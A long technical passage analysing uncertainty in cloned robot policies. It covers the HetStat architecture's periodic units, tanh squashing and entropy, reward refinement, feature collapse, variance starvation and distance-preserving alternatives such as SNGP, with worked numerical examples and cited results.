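Because the kernels are known, the one-demonstration example can also be repeated with ReLU units. With standard Gaussian weights and biases, scaled to a prior variance of 1 at the recorded position, the mean rises to 3.7 at a distance of 10 and the standard deviation to 9.3. Unlike a network with a single value for each weight, this model is uncertain as well as extreme. But after the tanh function, nearly all its commands would be close to full strength in one direction or the other.

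Sigmoid units flatten out on both sides of the origin. Far to the right, each unit stays near its upper or lower limit, so the network's output no longer depends on the state. Suppose the demonstrated action is again 1, but at s = 3 instead of at the origin. With standard Gaussian weights and biases and units that range from −1 to 1, the mean far to the right levels off at 0.93 instead of returning to zero, with a variance of 0.30.

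Locally stationary units come closest to the desired behaviour. The best-known type is the radial basis function, a bump that responds only to inputs near its centre. If the centres have a Gaussian distribution around the origin, the kernel is a stationary kernel multiplied by exp(−s²/2σ²) for each of its two inputs s, where σ sets the width of the region the bumps cover. One justification for this design is that the inputs will probably have a Gaussian distribution around the training data, but this assumption fails when a robot arm has drifted away from its demonstrations.

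With σ² = 3 and the other values unchanged, the variance is 0.01 at the demonstration, 0.46 at a distance of 1, 0.26 at 2 and 0.05 at 3. It rises as the demonstration loses its influence, then falls as the arm leaves the region covered by the bumps. Further out, every feature is close to zero, so the latent action is too, whatever the weights are. The mean has returned to its prior value, but the policy is nearly deterministic again. If the commands are joint velocities, the arm would almost hold still, which may well be a better response over the table's edge than random movement. But Watson and colleagues wanted a uniform distribution, and an observer who took low variance as a sign of familiarity would mistake these states for familiar ones.

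### Experiments with periodic units

Meronen and colleagues tested the theory on prediction and image classification, not on policies. In each comparison, the networks differed only in the activation function and weight distribution of the last hidden layer. The first test used a small two-dimensional classification problem and a layer of 30 hidden units. The researchers used a computationally intensive sampling method to estimate the distribution of the weights after training. Networks with periodic units became uncertain outside the training data, much like the Gaussian processes they approximate.

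Larger networks required approximations that took less computation. Meronen and colleagues scored predictions on four regression datasets by their average negative log probability density, where lower is better. For measurements of noise from aircraft wings, ReLU units scored 0.51. Radial basis functions scored 0.10 and sine units 0.14 when both were set up for a squared-exponential kernel, and sine units with a Matérn kernel scored 0.07. On the largest dataset, with 16,599 examples, ReLU and sine units scored almost the same. Sine units did worse at classifying positions from the game Connect Four, scoring between 0.61 and 0.66, compared with 0.57 for ReLU units and between 0.50 and 0.54 for locally stationary ones. The test examples in all these comparisons came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the results show that periodic units lose little accuracy, but they don't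 test the return to the prior.

In another experiment, networks trained on upright handwritten digits had to classify digits rotated in steps of 10 degrees. Every network's accuracy fell below 20% at some angles. The ReLU network remained the most confident. The stationary and locally stationary networks' average confidence fell further, but never below about 0.55, whereas a return to equal probabilities for the ten digits would have given 0.10. The results barely changed when Meronen and colleagues replaced the distribution over weights with a single best estimate, so the lower confidence came mostly from the trained features and hardly at all from the growth in variance that the theory describes.

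For the hardest test, they attached each type of layer to a fixed image network and trained the layer on CIFAR-10. They measured how well output variance separated CIFAR-10 test images from images in two other datasets. Each score below is the chance that an unfamiliar image produced higher output variance than a familiar one.

| Last hidden layer | House numbers | CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
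| ReLU | 0.961 | 0.974 |
| Radial basis functions | 0.987 | 0.976 |
| Sine, squared-exponential kernel | 0.988 | 0.942 |
| Locally stationary Matérn | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Sine, Matérn kernel | 0.981 | 0.965 |

Periodic units were slightly better than ReLU units at detecting house numbers and slightly worse at detecting CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Meronen and colleagues argue that CIFAR-100 images resemble the training images too closely to count as fully out of distribution. They regard it as an error that the ReLU network separated these photographs more easily than the very different house numbers. This defence is reasonable, but it does not favour periodic units over locally stationary ones, which also separated the house numbers more easily and scored about as well or better.

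In theory, locally stationary units lose their variance far from the data, so their good scores need an explanation. The features that the fixed image network passed to the last layer may have stayed within the region covered by the bumps. The scores also depend only on the order of the variances, so the locally stationary Matérn network could score well even though its variances were small on all three datasets.

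Classification is a lenient test of this difference, because when a classifier's outputs return to zero, all classes get equal probability even if the variance has disappeared. A Gaussian policy with an output of zero and no variance gives a single command. The variance therefore matters much more in a policy, and these experiments give little evidence that periodic units preserve it better in large networks.

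Meronen and colleagues also found networks with periodic units harder to train. Their less computationally demanding approximations often misjudged the uncertainty in the phases, so these needed many more hidden units than the sampling method did, typically about 100 for each input to the layer. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) raises a related problem with training a network's weight distribution to reproduce a stationary Gaussian process. The match usually holds only over the range of inputs used in that training, and beyond it the network can become overconfident or too uncertain. The proposed remedy builds on Meronen and colleagues' result but makes the shape of the periodic activation trainable.

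## From state to action in the HetStat policy

In HetStat, ordinary layers come before the periodic layer and a tanh function comes after it. Both affect whether the arm's commands are close to uniform beyond the table's edge. HetStat is short for "heteroscedastic stationary", where "heteroscedastic" means that the variance of the output depends on the input.

### From sensor readings to periodic features

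The state s, a list of numbers such as joint angles, speeds and object positions, first passes through ordinary layers. A narrow layer, the bottleneck, then compresses their output into a short list h(s). A matrix W̃, which starts out random, multiplies this list, and a periodic function f turns each of the resulting numbers into a feature:

φ(s) = f(W̃h(s)).

The rows of W̃ are the frequencies of the periodic units, but they now act on h instead of directly on s. Watson and colleagues used two sizes of network.

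| Stage | Simulated walking robots (Gym) | Simulated manipulation (robomimic) |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary layers | 256 units each | 1,024 units each |
| Bottleneck | 12 units | 48 units |
| Periodic layer | 256 triangle waves | 1,024 periodic ReLUs |

The kernel therefore measures the distance between bottleneck outputs. Two states count as close if the earlier layers map them to similar values of h, even if their sensor readings are very different.

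Watson and colleagues recommend giving the periodic layer fewer than about 20 inputs, because distance becomes less meaningful in higher dimensions. If the coordinates of h were independent Gaussian variables, the squared distance between two random points would have a standard deviation of 41% of its average in 12 dimensions and 20% in 48. In 376 dimensions, the size of the state in a simulated humanoid task, it would be 7%. When distances are nearly all the same, they are little help in identifying familiar states. The robomimic network has more than twice the recommended maximum number of inputs. Watson and colleagues explain that the robomimic tasks needed larger networks because the starting positions vary more, but they don't discuss how the wider bottleneck affects the return to the prior.

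### The latent mean and variance

Every motor i has its own weight vector, with mean μᵢ and covariance matrix Σᵢ, and all motors share the features. As in the linear model with random weights, the latent action zᵢ is Gaussian, with

mean mᵢ(s) = μᵢᵀφ(s) and variance vᵢ(s) = φ(s)ᵀΣᵢφ(s).

The network calculates these two numbers and draws zᵢ from the resulting distribution, so it never has to draw the weights themselves.

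As a small example, let h be a single number that equals 0 above the cup and π/2 over the table's edge. The features are a cosine and a sine at each of two frequencies, 0.5 and 1.5, scaled so that the feature vector always has length 1. They equal (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) above the cup and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) over the edge. Before training, the weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the latent action has mean 0 and variance 1 in both places.

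With an exact Bayesian update, one demonstration above the cup, with a latent action of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, moves the mean weights to about (0.70, 0, 0.70, 0). The demonstration depends only on the sum of the first and third weights, so the sum becomes nearly certain while their difference stays as uncertain as before. Above the cup, the latent action now has a mean of 0.99 and a variance of 0.01. Over the edge, the first and third features have opposite signs, so the latent action depends on the difference and still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

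This result depends on Σ recording that the two weights are now negatively correlated. A diagonal Σ cannot record this because it stores only a variance for each weight. It can bring the variance above the cup down to 0.01 only by cutting the variances of both weights to 0.01, which also lowers the variance over the edge to about 0.5.

In a wide layer of sine units the loss is greater, because nearly every unit responds at least a little to the recorded state. Suppose a diagonal Σ has to give a variance of 0.01 at one recorded state, and no weight's variance may exceed its prior value. The variance in distant states can then average at most about 18% of the prior variance. A full covariance matrix avoids this, but it has 32,896 separate entries per motor with 256 features and 524,800 with 1,024, which gives designers a reason to restrict it. Watson and colleagues and Palenicek and colleagues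 both write the covariance as a general matrix Σ and do not specify which form their networks use.

The periodic layer's features are bounded, so the latent mean and variance are also bounded for any form of Σ, however extreme the state. This prevents the unlimited growth that occurs in ReLU networks.

A high variance vᵢ can mean either that the demonstrators acted inconsistently in a state or that they never visited it, because the model has no separate term for noise in the expert's actions. A standard Gaussian-process model would include one, but Watson and colleagues fit the distribution of z directly and add only a small constant to keep the variance above zero.

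### From latent action to motor command

As in other Gaussian policies, the last step is a = tanh(z). The slope of tanh at z is 1 − tanh²(z), or 1 − a². At z = 0 the slope is 1, so a small interval of latent actions keeps its width. At z = 2 it is 0.07, so the same interval shrinks to 7% of its width but contains the same probability, and the density there is about 14 times higher. The density of a command is therefore

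q(a | s) = N(z; m, v) / (1 − a²), with z = artanh(a),

where N(z; m, v) is the Gaussian density. Taking logarithms turns the division into the change-of-variables term, −log(1 − a²). With several motors, each contributes its own term, and the network adds them up.

This term has no upper limit because 1 − a² goes to zero as the command approaches full strength. Watson and colleagues note that their software bounds the calculation near the command's limits to avoid infinite values.

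During learning, the robot draws a random z and sends tanh(z). Both groups made the policy deterministic when they measured performance, which Watson and colleagues describe as using the mean action. A HetStat policy that has fully returned to its prior has a latent mean of zero, so in these tests it would send the command 0 at every step instead of moving at random. The near-uniform behaviour therefore matters mainly while the robot is still learning. The effect of a zero command depends on the controller, since a joint velocity of zero holds the arm still, while a torque of zero may let it fall.

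### Why the latent variance has to settle at the right value

A larger latent variance makes the policy act more randomly only up to a point, because tanh maps all large latent actions to nearly the same command.

The entropy of the command is the entropy of the latent action plus the average logarithm of the slope:

H(a) = ½ log(2πeσ²) + E[log(1 − tanh²(z))].

Here σ is the latent standard deviation, the latent mean is 0, and logarithms are natural, so entropy is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). As σ grows, the first term rises like log σ, while the second eventually falls by about 1.6 for each unit increase in σ, so the entropy eventually decreases.

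For the table below, the average in the second term comes from numerical integration. The third column gives the share of the range that a uniform distribution with the same entropy would cover.

| Latent standard deviation | Entropy of the command (nats) | Equivalent share of the range | Commands above 90% of full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.89 | 20% | almost none |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 82% | 0.3% |
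| 0.87 | 0.684 | 99% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.670 | 98% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.00 | 50% | 46% |
| 3 | −1.10 | 17% | 62% |
| 10 | −10.9 | almost zero | 88% |
| Uniform distribution | 0.693 | 100% | 10% |

The entropy of a continuous variable can be negative, and here it is negative whenever the distribution is more concentrated than a uniform one over half the range. Commands have less entropy when the latent standard deviation is 3, because they pile up at the two limits, than when it is 0.1 and they cluster around zero.

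The entropy of the commands is highest when the latent Gaussian has a standard deviation near 0.87. The density then stays between 0.46 and 0.58 for commands up to 96% of full strength, compared with 0.5 for the uniform distribution, and drops to zero at the limits. No Gaussian latent action gives exactly uniform commands, which would require a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.91. But any Gaussian standard deviation from 0.7 to 1 keeps the entropy within 0.05 nats of the maximum possible.

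Far from the data, the latent variance therefore has to return to a constant that is roughly right. Palenicek and colleagues write this constant as σ² but give no value. If the variance grew without bound, as in the Bayesian ReLU model described earlier, the policy would not return to maximum-entropy actions. If a diagonal covariance instead reduces a prior variance of 1 to 0.18, the entropy of the command falls to about 0.40 nats, but the command's distribution is still much closer to uniform than it would be with a standard deviation of 3.

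Squashing changes a policy's entropy but not the KL divergence between two policies. Both densities contain the same factor 1/(1 − a²), and it cancels in their ratio. Palenicek and colleagues use this to calculate the penalty for departing from the cloned policy exactly from the latent Gaussians. For one motor, the divergence of a policy with mean m₁ and standard deviation σ₁ from one with m₂ and σ₂ is

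log(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²) / 2σ₂² − ½.

### Training the mean and the variance separately

A policy that outputs both a mean and a variance can treat a learnable pattern in its demonstrations as noise, so that a poor fit looks like real uncertainty. Training usually maximizes the Gaussian likelihood, which pulls the mean towards the recorded action with a strength equal to the error divided by the variance. For an error of 0.5, the pull is 50 if the variance is 0.01 but only 2 if it is 0.25. If the network hasn't yet learned a difficult movement, it can reduce its loss by raising the variance there, which weakens the pull that would have corrected the mean.

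Both groups use a loss that Stirn and colleagues proposed in 2023 under the name "faithful" regression. It adds up two parts:

loss = (a − m)² − log N(a; sg(m), v).

The squared error trains the mean, and its corrections to the mean don't depend on the variance. The likelihood trains the variance. The symbol sg means "stop gradient", an operation that passes a number forward unchanged but blocks corrections from flowing back through it. The likelihood therefore uses the mean without changing it. For a given mean, the best variance is the average squared error that remains.

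Another stop-gradient keeps the variance's gradients from reaching the shared features. Without it, the likelihood could change the features to improve the variance at the expense of the mean. The likelihood therefore adjusts only Σ. The ordinary layers, the bottleneck and the periodic units learn only from squared errors at recorded states, so this loss does not train them to place unfamiliar states far from the data.

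Watson and colleagues illustrate the effect on a one-dimensional regression problem, where the faithful loss made the mean much more accurate without harming the uncertainty estimates. They found during development that the loss improved later learning, though they do not consider it strictly necessary.

Palenicek and colleagues compare the recorded action with tanh(m), the squashed mean, in the squared-error part of their loss. This measures errors in units of motor command, but it hardly constrains large latent means, because m = 3 and m = 4 give commands of 0.995 and 0.999. The printed loss also has the wrong sign on the change-of-variables term. This error is harmless in cloning because the term depends only on the recorded action, not on the network's weights. The term matters when the policy chooses its own actions or when its density serves as a reward.

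In theory, the training objective should also include a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained weight distribution and the prior one, so that weights stay near the prior unless moving them helps fit the demonstrations. In their experiments, Watson and colleagues stopped training early instead of tuning the strength of this penalty. They report that longer training copies the expert more accurately but lowers the policy's entropy, eventually leaving too little exploration for reinforcement learning. The policy's spread therefore depends on when training stops as well as on the architecture. They used 25,000 training steps for most tasks, 50,000 for the robomimic tasks with numerical states and only 500 for the simulated humanoid, and write that these settings need adjusting when the number of motors or the amount of data changes much.

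### Is the random projection fixed or trained?

Palenicek and colleagues describe the matrix W̃, which they call V, as "a fixed random weight matrix" with entries from a standard Gaussian distribution. Watson and colleagues instead train it to reduce the underfitting described earlier, and found that this substantially improved cloning.

Both choices have precedents. In AWS Fortuna, a software library for estimating uncertainty, *Source code for fortuna.model.utils.random_features* describes the random-feature layer as a network with non-trainable weights. Sparse-spectrum Gaussian processes, a related family of models, train the frequencies. *Deep Random Feature Expansions*, a tutorial on stacking such models, still classes the single-layer version as stationary.

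In layers that pair each sine with a cosine, the prior variance is the same in every state whatever the frequencies are, because the squares of the two always add up to 1. Training can still damage the kernel's decay, for example by moving many frequencies close together so that their waves take much longer to fall out of step. Layers without such pairs, including the triangle-wave layers that Watson and colleagues used on the Gym tasks, also need the phases to stay well spread. The frequencies' statistics changed little in training, which is reassuring on both points, but measuring the kernel itself would give stronger evidence.

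Even with a fixed projection, the earlier layers can learn the length-scale, because doubling the bottleneck's outputs, h, has the same effect on the periodic units as doubling every frequency. The earlier layers can also stretch some directions of h more than others. With 12 bottleneck units and 256 periodic ones, the projection matrix has 3,072 entries. The earlier layers can reproduce the effect of changing it only when that change is equivalent to multiplying h by a 12 × 12 matrix, which has 144 entries. Training the projection also lets each frequency change separately, which may be what improved the cloning.

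Joe Watson co-wrote both papers, and the 2026 paper credits the architecture to the 2023 one, so "fixed" may describe the textbook construction rather than a change of design. Palenicek and colleagues report no comparison of the two options, and they planned to release their code only after the paper was accepted. Watson and colleagues have released their code for the walking robots and a simulated robot hand, but not for the robomimic tasks, which used the wide bottleneck. The published evidence favours training the projection for accurate cloning, but how this affects behaviour far from the data is still unknown.

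### Refining the reward on newly visited states

Watson and colleagues use the cloned policy for a second purpose that makes errors far from the data more costly. Their robots get no reward from the task, so the method derives one from the clone:

r(s, a) = α(log q(a | s) − log p(a)),

where q is the cloned policy, p is the uniform distribution and α is a temperature. An action that the clone considers more likely than chance earns a positive reward, and one that it considers less likely earns a negative reward. In an unfamiliar state, q should equal p, so every action should earn zero.

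With α = 1 and one motor, suppose the clone has a latent mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in a familiar state. The command 0, which holds the motor still, then earns a reward of about 2.1, and the command 0.4 earns about −6.7. In an unfamiliar state with a latent standard deviation of 0.87, all commands up to 96% of full strength earn between −0.09 and 0.15. But if the latent standard deviation there is 3, holding still earns −1.3 and a command at 99.9% of full strength earns 4.1. The robot would then learn to drive its joints to their limits over the edge of the table, because that would earn a higher reward than the demonstrated action above the cup.

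To reduce such errors, Watson and colleagues keep adjusting the reward while the robot learns, raising it for demonstrated actions and lowering it for actions the robot has taken. If the robot's actions came from q itself, the average of log q − log p would be the KL divergence of q from the uniform distribution, which is zero only when the two are equal. Lowering this divergence therefore pushes q towards uniform in the states the robot visited.

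Simply lowering the reward could go too far, because nothing would stop it from becoming more and more negative. Watson and colleagues therefore replace r in that part of the objective with

r − 1 + e^(−r).

This expression is zero at r = 0 and positive everywhere else. It is about 1.1 at r = 2 and 4.4 at r = −2, so minimising it pulls rewards towards zero, more strongly when they are negative. The actions come from a store of past experience rather than from q, so the link to the KL divergence is only approximate, but refinement was less stable without this change.

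In a one-dimensional example, refinement made an ordinary network's reward much more uniform outside the data, and its policy became more like a stationary one. HetStat changed less because it was already close to its prior there. On the walking tasks, refinement mattered most when there were few demonstrations. Watson and colleagues attribute this to the robot exploiting errors in the policy's approximate return to the prior. This suggests the architecture alone did not make the reward reliable enough.

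Refinement can correct the reward only in states the robot has visited, or in states similar to them. In the one-dimensional example, the visited states covered the whole range, but a real arm reaches the table's edge for the first time with whatever reward and policy the network produces there. Palenicek and colleagues use the task's own reward, so they don't need refinement, and they don't make a comparable correction to the cloned policy they use as a reference.

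## Where the return to the prior fails, and designs that secure it

Over the table's edge, a HetStat policy returns to near-uniform commands only if its earlier layers map that state to features unlike those of the demonstrations, it has enough periodic units, and training leaves the latent variance high away from the data. Most known remedies come from research on uncertainty in image classifiers and other predictive models.

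### Unfamiliar states with familiar features

Suppose the demonstrators' commands depended only on the gripper's position relative to the cup. The earlier layers can then fit every demonstration while discarding everything else, including the distance to the table's edge. Later, someone puts the cup at the edge and the arm drifts 10 cm to the left of it. The bottleneck's output is the same as it would be if the cup were in the middle of the table, so the policy is as confident as it was on the demonstrations. Discarding information also lets the network handle a cup in a new place, but the demonstrations don't show which differences are safe to ignore.

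Researchers call this failure feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies it in deep kernel learning, where a Gaussian process takes a neural network's features as its input. In one example with two classes of points in a plane, an unconstrained network mapped the plane onto a line, and a point far from both classes was mapped onto one of them.

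The cause is a term in the training objective that penalises the log determinant of the kernel matrix. For two training points with kernel value k and a noise variance of 0.01, the determinant is 1.01² − k². It equals 1.02 if the points are far apart (k = 0) and 0.02 if they coincide (k = 1). The network can therefore lower the penalty by moving training points closer together, but this also moves unfamiliar points onto them. HetStat's loss has no such term, but it doesn't keep features apart either.

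HetStat's bottleneck adds to the risk. Van Amersfoort and colleagues dropped a 25-unit bottleneck from an earlier model because it made collapse more likely, and HetStat's has only 12 units on the walking tasks. The simulated humanoid has 376 state variables, so at any state, small changes in at least 364 independent directions leave the bottleneck's output unchanged to first order. A wider bottleneck would discard less but make distances less meaningful.

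To measure the effect of collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two deep-kernel models on CIFAR-10 and tested whether they were more uncertain about house numbers than about familiar images. On this test, where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.498 and 0.876 without a constraint on the features, and 0.959 and 0.958 with one. The constrained versions also used a different type of network, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain.

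### Layers that preserve distance

The constraint requires the earlier layers to be bi-Lipschitz. The features of any two states a distance d apart must be between L₁d and L₂d apart, where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents distinct states from collapsing to the same features, and the upper bound keeps the features smooth.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced a network built on this idea, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). Its last layer resembles HetStat's, with random cosine features and Gaussian weights. Its earlier layers are residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. Spectral normalisation rescales a weight matrix according to the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, which lets the designer cap how much g stretches distances.

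If the cap is α, the corrections at two points a distance d apart differ by at most αd. The block's outputs are therefore at least (1 − α)d apart, and after B blocks the features are at least (1 − α)^B d apart. With a squared-exponential kernel of length-scale 1, the policy has almost returned to its prior once the features are 3 units from those of the data. The table shows how far a state must be from the data before the theorem guarantees this.

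| Cap α | Residual blocks | Lower bound L₁ | Distance at which the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.125 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.001 | about 3,100 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |

These are worst cases, in which every block shrinks the same difference as much as it can, so a trained network will usually do better. Most networks also fail to meet the theorem's conditions. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that the theorem requires as many features as inputs, and that a network that compresses its input cannot preserve every distance. They also advise against a very tight cap, because it pushes each block towards passing its input through unchanged.

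Spectral normalisation alone would not protect HetStat. It limits how much a layer can stretch the distances between states, but a plain layer can meet any such limit and still map every state to the same point, so HetStat would also need residual connections. Watson and colleagues considered combining the two but decided against it, partly because it might cause underfitting. They report that HetStat was approximately stationary without this change, citing their one-dimensional regression problem. That problem is a weak test for collapse because a network with a single input has very little information to discard.

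An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that omitting spectral normalisation can matter. They trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points. The variant closest to HetStat, which had a Gaussian-process output layer but no spectral normalisation, stayed highly confident in some places away from the data, particularly near a cluster of unfamiliar points. A network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary output layer also stayed highly confident away from the data. Only the network with both spectral normalisation and a Gaussian-process output layer became uncertain there.

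Even a perfect guarantee would apply only to the distance measure the designer chose, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that this choice is difficult for high-dimensional inputs. For the arm, lowering the gripper by 1 cm may matter more than moving the cup by 5 cm, even though the cup's movement is larger in centimetres.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its spread in the training data, can also loosen the upper bound. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that it stretched some features by a factor of up to about 12, so they capped the stretching too. Palenicek and colleagues use batch normalisation in their policy network. The stretching makes the features less smooth, so the policy may generalise less well near the demonstrations, but it doesn't cause collapse.

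SNGP detects unfamiliar inputs well. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) counts it among the strongest single-network methods, with results that match an ensemble's for little more computation than one prediction. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still uses residual blocks with spectral normalisation to prevent collapse. It is less clear whether these models fail in other ways, and *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) leaves that question open.

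### More data than features

Even if the earlier layers keep unfamiliar states apart, the periodic layer can still fail to return fully to the prior, because a finite number of waves never cancel completely. With D random sine units, the kernel between distant states varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√D, which is 0.06 for 256 units and 0.03 for 1,024. With 256 units, after one demonstration with a latent action of 1, the latent mean in a distant state would typically be about 0.06 above or below zero and the variance would be above 0.99, errors small enough that they hardly matter.

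The latent mean in distant states is larger when nearby demonstrations have different actions. If features have length 1, its typical size is |w̄|/√D, where |w̄| is the length of the mean weight vector and D is the number of units. Fitting two demonstrations one length-scale apart, with latent actions of 1 and −1, requires a weight vector of length 2.2, which gives a distant mean of about 0.14 with 256 units. If the demonstrations are only a quarter of a length-scale apart, the weight vector's length rises to 6.1 and the distant mean to 0.38.

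The variance is more likely to fail to return to its prior value. Each demonstration reduces uncertainty about the weights along its feature vector, and a layer with D units has only D independent directions. The feature vectors of distant states are, on average, spread evenly over all D directions. If the demonstrations have determined the weights along m directions, the variance in distant states averages about (1 − m/D) times its prior value.

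The policy's entropy stays high through much of this loss. With a prior variance of 1, fixing half the directions leaves a latent standard deviation of 0.71, and the commands remain close to uniform. Fixing three-quarters leaves a standard deviation of 0.5, and the commands have the entropy of a uniform distribution over 82% of the range. Once the data have fixed every direction, the policy is almost deterministic everywhere.

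Extra data can constrain the weights in more directions even if it all comes from one small region. Suppose the recorded feature vectors have a component of 0.01 along some direction, and the noise variance is 0.01. The weights keep 99% of their prior variance in that direction after one recorded action, 50% after 100 and 1% after 10,000. An exact Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel has infinitely many directions, so a distant state always depends on some that the data barely constrain.

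In *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces* (2017), Wang, Gehring and colleagues named this problem variance starvation. They used 1,000 Fourier features to approximate a Gaussian process with a one-dimensional input. The confidence bounds were reasonable with 100 observations and poorer with 1,000. With 5,000, the variance was far smaller than the exact model's. They found the problem serious once the number of observations approached or exceeded the number of features. The 25 demonstrations in the door task of Rudner and colleagues contain 5,000 recorded actions, about 20 times the number of periodic units in the smaller HetStat network.

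SNGP has the same weakness. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained it on points with a gap in the middle. With 1,000 points it was very uncertain in the gap, but with a million it was as certain there as on the data. Variance starvation may also have affected a pendulum swing-up agent in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020). The agent used its model's uncertainty to decide where to explore, and with 1,296 random features it did worse than an agent that simply exploited what it knew. The problem did not appear with 625 features chosen by a numerical integration rule instead of at random.

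A wider layer postpones the problem, but the computation needed for inference with random features grows with the cube of their number, according to *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024).

### Corrections centred on the data

Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors*, trace variance starvation to the waves themselves. Waves are an efficient way to represent a function with the same statistics everywhere, but a trained model is certain near its data and uncertain elsewhere. They therefore use waves only for the prior and add a separate correction for the data:

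f(s) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼk(s, zⱼ).

The first sum is a random function drawn from the prior. The second adjusts that function near a set of points zⱼ so that it agrees with the data. Each adjustment is a kernel centred on one point and decays to zero with distance, so the prior stays in place far from these points, however many observations there are.

Those points can be the recorded states or a smaller set that summarises them, known as inducing points. Van Amersfoort and colleagues' model, DUE, combines inducing points with distance-preserving layers. Its uncertainty in the gap was similar with a thousand data points and with a million. On CIFAR-10 it needed only 10 inducing points and ran 3% slower than an ordinary classifier.

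An exact Gaussian process uses every recorded state as a centre. For 5,000 recorded actions, the approximate number of multiplications is as follows, ignoring constant factors.

| Model | To fit the data | To find the variance in one new state |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10⁷ |
| 100 inducing points | 5 × 10⁷ per pass | 10⁴ |
| 256 random features, full covariance | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 6.6 × 10⁴ |

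A modern computer can do the exact fit for a small set of demonstrations in seconds. The last column matters more in reinforcement learning, because each update compares the learning policy with its reference policy in a whole batch of states. The exact fit also scales poorly to larger datasets. With 200 demonstrations of 200 steps each, it takes 512 times as long, and the kernel matrix fills 12.8 gigabytes.

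Rudner and colleagues used a Gaussian process as their reference policy. Palenicek and colleagues chose a network to avoid the scaling problem and so that the clone's weights could initialise the learning policy. A Gaussian process on raw sensor readings has no learned features to collapse, but Liu and colleagues note that such models tend to generalise poorly when the input has many dimensions.

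*Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* (2019) uses a simpler correction, which increases the variance by k(s, s) − φ(s)ᵀφ(s), the part of the prior variance that the features fail to represent. This works for features built from the data points, because they shrink towards zero far from the data. It would do nothing for a layer of paired sines and cosines, because their squares add up to the full prior variance in every state. The correction is then always zero, even when the data have reduced the variance to almost nothing.

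### What gradient descent does to the covariance

The calculations so far assume a Bayesian update of the weights. HetStat instead fits its covariance matrix Σ by gradient descent until the predicted variance matches the errors at recorded states. The loss covers only those states, so the return to the prior elsewhere is only a tendency, and its strength depends on the form of Σ and the course of training.

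Consider a diagonal Σ with weight variances σᵢ². With sine features scaled to an average squared length of 1, the latent variance in state s is

v(s) = (2/D) Σ σᵢ² sin²(ωᵢs + bᵢ) = (1/D) Σ σᵢ² − (1/D) Σ σᵢ² cos(2ωᵢs + 2bᵢ).

The first term on the right is the average weight variance, which is the same in every state. Only the second term, a sum of waves, can make the variance lower near the data than elsewhere. It can do this around a single recorded state, where training can keep variances high for the units whose output is close to zero. If the data are broad, each wave goes through several cycles across them and averages to almost zero, so the average variance on the data is nearly the same as the average far away. If training lowers the average on the data to 0.01, the average far away also falls to about 0.01, and the policy keeps most of its commands within a narrow part of the range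 in unfamiliar states.

How broad the data must be depends on the frequencies. If the data have a Gaussian spread of τ, a wave's average over them is multiplied by exp(−2ω²τ²). This reduction can be small for a slow wave in one dimension, such as one with ω = 0.16 and τ = 2, where the factor is 0.81. But in a 12-unit bottleneck with standard Gaussian frequencies, the squared length of ω is about 12, so a spread of only half a length-scale in each direction gives a factor of 0.0025. A diagonal covariance cannot be small across such data and large elsewhere.

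A policy with a full covariance matrix Σ can return to the prior in unfamiliar states, as long as the data leave enough directions free. Plain gradient descent changes Σ only along the feature vectors of recorded states, so any direction perpendicular to all of them keeps its prior variance. However, optimisers such as Adam rescale the update to each entry of the matrix separately, which spreads changes into other directions. The earlier layers also learn at the same time, so the recorded states' feature vectors keep moving. Training can reduce the variance along a direction before the feature vectors move away from it, leaving no data there to restore the variance. This may partly explain why longer training lowered the entropy of Watson and colleagues' policies.

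An engineer could check for the damage using only the trained weights. If the features have an average squared length of 1 and the weights had a prior variance of 1, the variance in distant states averages tr(Σ)/D. This average should be between about 0.5 and 1 for near-uniform commands, and |w̄|/√D should be small. The check assumes that the periodic layer receives unusual inputs in unfamiliar states, so it would miss feature collapse.

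SNGP keeps the random frequencies fixed, trains the mean weights and then calculates the covariance in a final pass through the data, rather than fitting it by gradient descent. For regression with noise variance σ², the inverse of Σ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ/σ² over all recorded states. The same calculation would suit Palenicek and colleagues' reference policy, which stays frozen during reinforcement learning, and it would require inverting only one matrix. But it would need a separate estimate of how much the demonstrators' actions varied in each state, and it would still suffer from variance starvation.

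### Density gates

A designer can also do without a stationary kernel and switch to the fallback distribution explicitly. Liu and colleagues derive the best way to do this for a classifier. If the true labels of unfamiliar inputs could follow any distribution, the prediction with the lowest worst-case error is

p(y | x) = P(x is familiar) × p_model(y | x) + P(x is unfamiliar) × uniform(y).

This holds for a family of scoring rules that includes the log score. It is also the target rule for HetStat with a gradual switch. But the proof depends on treating every label alike, so it would not justify uniform motor commands if only some commands could break the arm.

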